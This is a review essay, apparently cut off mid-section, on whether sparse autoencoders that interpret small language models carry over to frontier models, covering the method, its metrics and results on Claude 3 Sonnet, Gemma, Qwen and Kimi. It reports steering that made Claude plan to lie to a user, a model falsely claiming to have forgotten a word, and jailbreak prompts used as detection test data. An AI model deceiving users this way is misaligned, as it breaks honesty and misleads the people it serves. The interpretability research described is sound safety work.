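# Do Sparse Autoencoders Explain Frontier Models? What Carries Over from Small Models and What Remains Unknown

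## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it would mean for its success to carry over

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, most often a language model. The SAE rebuilds that activity from a few active units out of thousands or millions, and researchers hope that each unit will correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a legal phrase. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the field exists because developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

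SAEs first drew wide attention in 2023, when they succeeded on language models far smaller than the ones people use. Researchers disagree about whether that success extends to the largest models, partly because they have meant several things by "success."

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes something from this list and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, whose hidden units are the model's neurons. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one place, such as the residual stream or a part of a layer. Geometrically, it is an arrow in a space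 with one dimension for each number in the list.

Trying to understand a neural network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it fired tells an observer very little.

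One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features (properties that it represents) than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) produced this effect in tiny networks that had two dimensions for storing five features. When the features were active all the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

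Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours, and at about −0.81 on the other two. A threshold that zeroes small and negative values removes this interference as long as two features seldom fire together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that the threshold also shrinks the genuine values, and that a purely linear readout would need a much larger width, one that grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. Researchers disagree about whether large models store their features this way.

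Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by forcing neurons to fire one at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Ordinary training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives the model a lower loss. The remaining option was to train the model as usual and decompose it afterwards.

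### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

An SAE has to turn a short list of numbers into a much longer one. This is impossible in general, because infinitely many long lists fit the same short one. It becomes possible when the long list is nearly all zeros, although finding the best such list exactly is computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues used an approximate method partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

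Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard encoder and decoder as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and the two b terms are learned offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, as researchers call a unit of the SAE, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. All the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder simply multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds them up. Training then minimises

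$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second adds up all the strengths and charges for them at a rate λ, which keeps most latents at zero. Unfortunately it also pulls down the strengths of the latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, avoided this with an older variant that keeps only the k largest latents and zeroes the rest:

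$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The loss is then just the first term, and the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ.

A case with two dimensions fits on paper. Let the dictionary hold three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let the offsets be zero, and let the activation be x = (1.7, 0.9). With the first and third latents at strength 1, the decoder gives

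(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8).

The reconstruction error is (0.1, 0.1), with squared length 0.02. The squared length of x is 2.89 + 0.81 = 3.70, so the squared error is about 0.5 percent of that.

The first two latents at strengths 1.7 and 0.9 would rebuild x perfectly, but the penalty makes the total loss higher. With λ = 0.2, that solution has a loss of 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52, while the imperfect one has a loss of 0.02 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.42. The first and third latents could also rebuild x exactly, at strengths 1.025 and 1.125, but the loss would be 0.43, slightly more than with the small error left in place. The pull on strengths just mentioned is why the small error remains.

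The example also shows why the encoder does more than measure how far x points along each of the three directions. Those measurements would be 1.7, 0.9 and 1.74, so all three latents would fire, because the directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues therefore let the encoder learn its own weights. They found that the encoder weights of similar latents tilt away from each other, which reduces this interference.

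The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, (0.1, 0.1) here, is the reconstruction error. Papers usually report its squared size relative to some baseline; Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always guessing the average activation. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and in the example it is 2. Neither number shows whether the missing part mattered to the model. To find out, researchers put x̂ back into the model in place of x, let the model carry on, and check how much worse it predicts the next token. Loss recovered expresses the result as a fraction:

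$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

L_intact is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss with the activation set to zero. An SAE that reconstructed the activation perfectly would score 100 percent.

This measure can make an SAE look much better than it is. Zeroing out the residual stream damages a model so much that even a poor reconstruction closes most of the gap. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by this formula. Yet with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute.

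### The experiments of 2023

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, chose a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest that still needed decomposing. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion samples of its neuron activity and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Of its latents, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million and behaved oddly. The team set both groups aside, which left 3,636.

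One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. Deleting the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and no single neuron served the same function. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a similar latent whose activity correlated with the first at 0.91.

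The team said it picked such cases because they were easy to check, so the test of typical latents matters more. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at samples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if you look only at their strongest activations. He scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons, on a scale where 14 was the maximum and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis about what he was rating.

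Ratings from a single member of the team are weak evidence, even when blinded. But the gap was very large, and an automated test also favored the latents. Given a written description of a latent, Anthropic's model Claude was right 74 percent of the time about which next tokens the latent promotes, compared with 58 percent for neurons and 50 percent for guessing. The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. It found many latents for single tokens but little else that anyone could interpret, which suggests that the richer latents reflect something the model learned. The 4,096 latents recovered 79 percent of the loss, and a dictionary of 131,072 recovered 94.5 percent. These percentages are measured against removing one MLP layer, which is a stricter baseline than removing the whole residual stream.

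A second group, working outside the large laboratories, reached much the same result in parallel. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They had a language model describe each latent from samples of text, then use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. Each latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, SAE latents scored higher than individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The scores were still modest (the first five latents in one early layer ranged from −0.11 to 0.57), and the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 one of the statistical decompositions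 scored as well as the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE offered minimal improvement. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether SAEs do worse in late layers or whether their scoring, which considered only what activates a latent, misses latents that are best understood by their effect on the output.

The fade is a small reason for caution about extrapolating, and it appeared even in tiny models. Bricken and colleagues called applying SAEs to frontier models one of the most important open questions, and they were hopeful about the answer.

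### Four things that "it carries over" can mean

Saying that SAEs carry over to large models can mean that the training still works, that the latents are still as readable, that they are useful for some purpose, or that they explain how the model reaches its outputs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, and ask for different evidence in each case. The distinctions matter because success in one sense does not guarantee success in the next.

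Training succeeds if the SAE reaches a low reconstruction error with few active latents and without most of its latents becoming permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues achieved this on GPT-4, where only 7 percent of their 16 million latents were dead. They note in a footnote that an SAE of unlimited width could give every possible activation its own latent. Such an SAE would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, but it would contain no useful structure. Problems also appear in much less extreme cases. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 percent of the features with k set to 20 but only 23.4 percent with k set to 50, even though a larger k makes reconstruction easier.

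Readable latents may still not help with a particular task. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on the concept of refusing a harmful request, which matters for safety. SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally had no good latent for it, even when their other latents looked sensible, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts did. Usefulness also depends on how well other methods do the same task. One test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations) to control which language the model wrote in. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a direction built from SAE latents scored 42.3, and one taken straight from the residual stream scored 84.5. The two methods acted at different layers, which may explain part of the gap, but someone who only wanted to control the language would have had no reason to use the SAE.

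Finally, a latent can be useful without explaining anything. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the subject of the sentence, but no downstream layer reads it. Downstream layers do read the second, but it is always 0, and the model gets its answer by another route. If an experimenter copies the activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a sentence with +1 into a sentence with −1, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the second entry is no longer 0, the answer changes, as it would if the diagonal carried the model's own representation of the subject. The edit controls the output, but it gives a false picture of how the model works because it acts through a path the model never used before.

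Readable features do not close this gap either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. Sharkey and colleagues point out the more basic problem that an SAE decomposes the activations going into and out of a mechanism without describing the mechanism itself. Transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what a layer computes, are one response to this problem.

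The 2023 papers presented some evidence for all four claims on small models, most of it about readability. Researchers who report a result on a large model need to say which of the four claims it supports.

### What sets a frontier model apart

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Frontier models in 2026 typically differ from the models that Bricken, Cunningham and their colleagues studied in size, architecture, training and use. The details vary, and they are partly guesswork because developers publish little about the insides of their leading systems.

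Early researchers worried most about the difference in size. Bricken and colleagues calculated that for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 latents per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters. They thought training it might cost more than training the model itself, and a large model has many such layers. Gao and colleagues later found that, within a family of models built like GPT-4, an SAE needs more latents to reach the same error on a larger model.

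Many frontier models are also mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks. An SAE on the residual stream can still be trained as usual, since every token still has one running list of numbers. The routing matters more for an SAE on the neurons, like the 2023 one, because each block processes only the tokens sent to it, and a dictionary for one block covers only a fraction of the layer's work. The design might conceivably help interpretation, too. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that with enough experts, each active rarely enough, single experts could become readable by themselves.

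Another difference is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its whole answers turn out, whereas the models of 2023 only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Bricken and colleagues found two latents in their one-layer model that form a loop through the text it writes. One fires on capitalised words and makes an underscore more likely. The underscore activates the other, which makes another capitalised word more likely, so the model writes names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. The model had not learned to coordinate the two latents, because it never trained on its own output. A model trained with reinforcement learning does train on its own output, and they speculated that such loops could evolve together there as working parts.

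Loops of this kind matter much more in long reasoning. A frontier model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and each step depends on what it has already written. But an SAE describes only one layer's activation on one token. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on passages of 64 tokens, which are long enough to identify a topic or a turn of phrase but far too short to contain an extended argument. When a model uses tools to run a search or a program and reads the result, some of the causes of its next action also lie outside the network, so a dictionary of its activations cannot include them.

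Which models count as "frontier" changes over time. In spring 2024, Gao and colleagues called GPT-4 a frontier model, which was a fair description at the time, and Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, another commercial model. Both studies went far beyond a single layer of 512 neurons, but they are evidence about only two models of that period. We need separate evidence to know whether their findings hold for models trained by other methods to do longer and more independent work.

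## The case that the method carries over

Optimists expect SAEs to work on still larger models because the method has worked at every size tried so far. Researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer model and got latents that people could read. They then applied nearly the same recipe, with more compute, to larger models and got readable latents each time.

When the one-layer result came out, the idea that the method would carry over to large models was mostly a hope. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the method could have failed to scale because the engineering became impractical or because large models worked in a fundamentally different way. Their study of Claude 3 Sonnet is still the main evidence optimists cite.

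### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model, in March 2024 without disclosing its parameter count. The company's researchers studied the fine-tuned version that customers were using. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because the residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features. This choice also eased a problem they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. The residual stream combines the parts of a feature that earlier layers contribute, but an SAE trained there still misses what later layers add.

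*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. It used the standard loss, except that the penalty multiplied each latent's strength by the length of its direction. Without this change, an SAE could cut a latent's strength from 1 to 0.1, make its direction ten times longer, and get the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

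The best evidence that the method carries over is that, over the range Templeton and colleagues tested, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best number of latents and the best number of training steps also followed power laws, and the team used these curves to decide how long to train the largest SAE. If small runs predict what a large run will achieve, scaling up depends on having enough compute. But the curves predict the training loss, which the team stresses is only a proxy for interpretable latents that explain the model's behaviour. In their experience low loss tended to go with readable latents, but they had no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary.

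### How readable the latents were

The team first examined four latents with simple interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 pieces of text for each latent, from 0 for text unrelated to the latent's description to 3 for a clean fit. Text fitted the description very well when it activated the latent strongly, and less well when the activation was weak. For example, the bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport latent to mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

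Four hand-picked latents are weak evidence about the millions of others, so the team also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each one and used it to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents on average, as in the one-layer model. The latents also mostly did not duplicate individual neurons. For 82 percent of the latents that the team sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

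These tests show that the concept is usually present when a latent fires strongly, but not that the latent fires whenever the concept is present, which the team found much harder to measure. A latent that responded to only half of all mentions of the bridge could still get a perfect score. As a basic check, the team gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active on average in each language.

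Some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were much more abstract than any in the one-layer model, where a latent might predict common nouns after "the" in biology text. One Sonnet latent responds to errors in code. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in directions written in English, and it also fires on division by zero and invalid inputs. Another fires on the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function adds only by calling another function that does. The more sophisticated model therefore yielded more sophisticated latents, as one would hope if the method captures what a model has learned.

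The latents also respond to images, although the team trained the SAEs only on text. The bridge latent fires on pictures of the bridge, and a latent for backdoors in code fires on pictures of hidden cameras. This matters to optimists because a dictionary used for safety has to work on inputs unlike its training data. SAEs don't always generalise this well. For example, SAEs trained on web-style text have had trouble with refusal.

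### Steering and the safety-relevant latents

To test whether the latents affect the model's behavior, the team split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error. At every token, they set one latent to a chosen strength, left the error unchanged, and ran the rest of the model on the edited activation.

When the team set the bridge latent to ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning up the code-error latent made the model invent an error message for correct code. Turning the same latent strongly negative made it give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. When the team turned up the addition latent and asked about a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

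The team interpreted each latent by looking only at what activates it, then correctly predicted what steering would do in contexts where the latent was normally inactive. This is good evidence that the interpretations are meaningful. But the team usually had to set latents above their highest observed activation, and at around 100 times that maximum the model produced nonsense. They suspect that several related latents normally activate together, so one alone must be unusually strong to have the same effect. Whether or not they are right, steering at such strengths is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses a latent.

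Deleting latents at their natural strength is more informative about that. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed latents one at a time. The five that did most to favour "Sacramento" over "Albany" were latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are the intermediate steps one would expect. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the important latents mostly reflected the input or the output and revealed no interesting steps in between.

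The latents that attracted the most interest related to safety, including latents for security holes in code, flattery, secrecy, power-seeking, scam emails and biological weapons. Many of these could also be used to steer the model. Turning up the latent for unsafe code made the model write a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. Turning up the secrecy latent made it plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. In another test, the team asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When the team turned it up, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

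Templeton and colleagues hoped that latents like these would eventually let people reliably tell whether a model is lying, and that interpretability could become a "test set for safety" for models that look safe in training. They claimed only that many of the latents were plausibly useful for safety, and said they had not shown that any actually were. A wide range of training text includes many stories about betrayal, so it would be surprising if a model trained on it had no representation of betrayal, and a model can represent a lie without telling one.

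They also compared latents with a simpler steering method, which takes the average activation on examples of a concept and subtracts the average on contrasting examples. In seven cases where steering with a latent worked, the simpler method was similarly effective in two and failed in five. The setup favored SAEs because the team had selected cases where the latents already worked and gave the simpler method only one or two examples of each kind. They acknowledge that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

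### Suites for open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so they rely on SAEs for open models to check whether the result is general. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, list several public suites of SAEs. Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models, Llama Scope covers the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family. He, Wang and colleagues argue that finding interpretable latents in so many model families reflects something general about how large language models organise information.

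The team that develops the Qwen models released its own suite of SAEs with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It covers seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, including two mixture-of-experts models. The Sonnet study looked at one layer, whereas the Qwen team trained two SAEs for each layer of each model, or 544 in total. They report that almost all of these SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents, whereas 65 percent of the latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary were dead. Better training probably explains some of the improvement, but the Qwen dictionaries are also far smaller, with at most about 128,000 latents, and dead latents were rare in the smallest Sonnet dictionary too.

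The Qwen team mainly wants to use the latents to improve models. In one example, a model answering an English prompt unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the latents by how active they were on the answer and found one for Chinese near the top. When they suppressed it, the Chinese disappeared. They also used latents during training to discourage language-mixing and reduce endless repetition. A developer with such a problem may not care whether the dictionary is complete, as long as it contains the right latent.

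He et al. trained a separate suite of SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and measured its quality in more detail. They covered three places in every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they released SAEs for only the first nine layers and did not evaluate them systematically.

In the smallest model, the SAEs explained much of the variance almost everywhere, but the model did not always predict text well from the reconstructions. On the residual stream and the MLP outputs, the reconstructions preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next three, and then gradually improved. Allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the predictions. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the SAEs on the MLP outputs of the middle layers explained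 notably less variance than those at other places. Two models this close in size cannot establish a trend, but they show that SAE quality varies a good deal within a single model, so a good result at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

He and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse every request by adding the direction of a refusal latent. In the 4-billion-parameter model, refusals of unsafe requests on one test set rose from 68.5 to 95 percent, and refusals of safe requests rose from 3.2 to 51.6 percent. The smaller model's refusals rose less, from 59.5 to 76 percent for unsafe requests and from 4.4 to 9.6 percent for safe ones. Steering with a random latent instead lowered the larger model's refusals of unsafe requests to 2.3 percent. This shows that the choice of latent matters, but the scoring only looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an incoherent answer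 would also have counted as a failure to refuse.

### A trillion parameters

The largest model cited as evidence that the method carries over is Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes its work on the model in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. The achievement is mostly one of engineering. Training the SAE required activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer, which took up about 33 terabytes even after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year.

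Goodfire instead modified software that companies use to serve large models to many users at once. This software splits the model across eight processors, cuts long texts into chunks, and mixes text from unrelated requests, so the engineers had to trace each activation back to its source. They recorded the residual stream just after the processors had combined their partial results. They also had the model process existing text in parallel instead of generating new text one token at a time. This setup processed 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-processor machine. Ten such machines could do the whole job in six hours.

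Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its latents to steer the model, including in the middle of its reasoning. This settles a practical worry from 2023 by showing that a fairly small company can train an SAE on a model of this size. It provides much less evidence about the quality of the latents. Goodfire shows examples and demonstrations of steering but, unlike the Sonnet study, it does not report a reconstruction error or compare random latents with neurons. Goodfire also used less than half as much data as Bricken and colleagues used for their one-layer model, even though a layer of a trillion-parameter model presumably represents far more information.

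Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, argues in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that interpretability's reputation as a science of toy models is out of date. He says Goodfire has repeated one of its results on Kimi and on GLM, another family of large open models. The result concerns predicting what a model will learn from a set of training data by looking at which features the data activates. If the replication holds up, it is evidence that interpretability is useful at a larger scale than earlier work reached, but so far the only source for it is Goodfire itself.

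However, Balsam thinks the simplest picture of SAEs is incomplete. In his view, models often arrange related concepts in shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week, and a list of separate directions misses the relationships between them. For example, steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which does not correspond to any day. Goodfire now also uses methods that give each feature several dimensions. So it is optimistic about interpreting large models in general, with SAEs as one tool among several.

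### Moving features from small models to larger ones

So far, the evidence consists of separate successes on separate models. If large and small models actually share features, there would be a reason to expect those successes to continue. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this by learning simple maps between the residual streams of a small model A and a larger model B from the same family:

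$$T_\uparrow(x_A) = P_\uparrow x_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(x_B) = P_\downarrow x_B + b_\downarrow$$

Each map multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant. Training makes the mapped activation as close as possible to the one that the other model computes on the same text, with a penalty if mapping there and back does not return the original. An SAE trained on A can then process activations from B:

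$$\hat{x}_B = T_\uparrow\big(\mathrm{SAE}_A(T_\downarrow(x_B))\big)$$

Because the maps are so simple, they can be absorbed into the encoder and decoder, and the result is an ordinary SAE for B.

An SAE transferred from a smaller model to a larger one does not work very well at first. When Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version, the unexplained share of the variance doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the larger model has more dimensions, and the transferred SAE can only read and write as many as the smaller model had. It therefore can't fully capture features that use the additional dimensions.

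The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia models, an SAE trained from this starting point explained about 90 percent of the variance with 30 to 50 percent less compute than one trained from scratch. This saving accounts for the compute used to learn the maps, but not for the compute used to train the small model's SAE. The result comes from transferring an SAE between models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the saving may be quite different for a model thousands of times larger.

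Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, also transferred well between the two Pythia models. Across eight classification tasks, probes using the transferred latents performed nearly as well as those using the larger model's own latents, as long as Chen and colleagues retrained the final classifier. Steering directions had mixed success between the two Gemma models. After transfer, directions that changed the language of the answer worked about as well as before for some languages and hardly at all for others.

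Results also depended on the kind of feature. Certain classes of functional features, which researchers identify by what they do inside a model rather than by topic, kept their roles after transfer. Semantic features, which concern meaning, transferred noticeably differently from structural ones. So it is risky to generalise from a few features that transfer well.

Chen and colleagues' experiment supports a moderate version of the optimists' view, that models of different sizes share much of their structure. It gives less support to the idea that a large model differs from a small one only by having more of the same kind of structure. When they fed mapped activations from the smaller Gemma model into the later layers of the larger one, the larger model's prediction loss was 39 percent higher than normal. The increase was 11 percent for a pair of GPT-2 models and 27 percent for the Pythia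 pair. The models in each pair also came from one family and were trained on the same data, which should make their features more alike than those of unrelated models.

### Presence and coverage

The strongest objection to this case is that readable examples show that some features are present, but not how much of the model they cover. Researchers could find thousands of excellent latents in a model and still miss most of what it represents. Templeton and colleagues found that even their largest Sonnet dictionary lacked latents for some information the model clearly had.

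Optimists argue that coverage improves predictably with dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million words. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. On this view, the gaps come mostly from rare concepts and limited budgets, and aren't evidence that the method has stopped working.

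A dictionary can represent a concept without having a single latent for it. For example, if a dictionary has no latent for New York City but has one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together identify the city. This makes coverage harder to judge, because a researcher who searches for a single latent may miss a concept that several latents represent together.

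The weak part of the case is how much compute the method needs. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself. They concluded that the field needs far more efficient algorithms. Goodfire's engineering makes collecting activations much faster, and model stitching at best halves the compute needed to train the autoencoders, but these savings are far too small to make up the difference.

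## The case that the success was limited from the start

Sceptics question how much SAEs achieved even on small models, while optimists take that success as given and ask how far it will continue. On small and mid-sized open models, researchers can compare SAEs directly with simpler methods. Several groups did this in 2025, and the SAEs usually did worse. If a readable dictionary for a 9-billion-parameter model does not help anyone detect or control things better than older tools do, there is less success to carry over to frontier models than the Golden Gate Bridge latent suggests.

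### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and released the Gemma Scope suite. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team published negative results and announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They reasoned that nobody can check a dictionary directly against a model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. But they argued that if SAEs will eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something possible that was difficult before.

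The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made other alarming prompts harmless by asking the model only to count the words in them. To test on unfamiliar data, they used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless disguises, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the unfamiliar set had 3,850.

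They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A linear probe on the residual stream scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data.

The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data than a probe on the whole activation. The team had expected the reverse because they thought the probe on the whole activation would pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and that one limited to a few meaningful latents would not.

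The SAEs may have done worse because they had been trained on too little conversation, so the team trained them further on chats. That closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its score dropped by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. So the reconstructions were missing some of the information the probe needed.

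### Why labels favour the probe

A linear probe gives each number in the activation a weight, and training picks the weights that best separate the labelled examples. If w is the list of weights, d_i the direction of latent i, and e the reconstruction error, the probe's score (apart from a constant) is

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + w \cdot e$$

The score therefore depends on every active latent and on whatever the SAE missed. A classifier restricted to a few latents can give them any weights, but it can't use the other latents or the SAE's error. It will perform worse if the model spreads a concept thinly over many latents, or if part of the concept is in the error.

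The chosen latents may also include or exclude the wrong cases. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B that detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUROC is 0.64. The latent responded more weakly to the phrase in all 15 other languages tested than in English, and not at all in French.

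In a simplified version of this task, suppose that an activation has two entries. The first, x₁, is 1 if the text mentions a living room and 0 otherwise, and the second, x₂, is 1 for English and −1 for French. Suppose the SAE, trained mostly on English text, has learned a latent with strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). An English sentence about a living room has activation (1, 1), which gives the latent a strength of 0.5. Any other English sentence has activation (0, 1), which gives zero. The latent therefore detects mentions of a living room perfectly in English, but it can't detect them in French, where x₂ is −1 and its strength is always zero.

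Now build the simplest kind of linear probe from the English sentences alone, by subtracting the average negative example from the average positive one:

(1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0).

This probe's score does not depend on language, because language did not differ between the two labelled groups. It scores French sentences about living rooms 1 and other French sentences 0. The probe was built from labels that marked the relevant distinction, whereas the SAE's directions were fixed before anyone chose a task.

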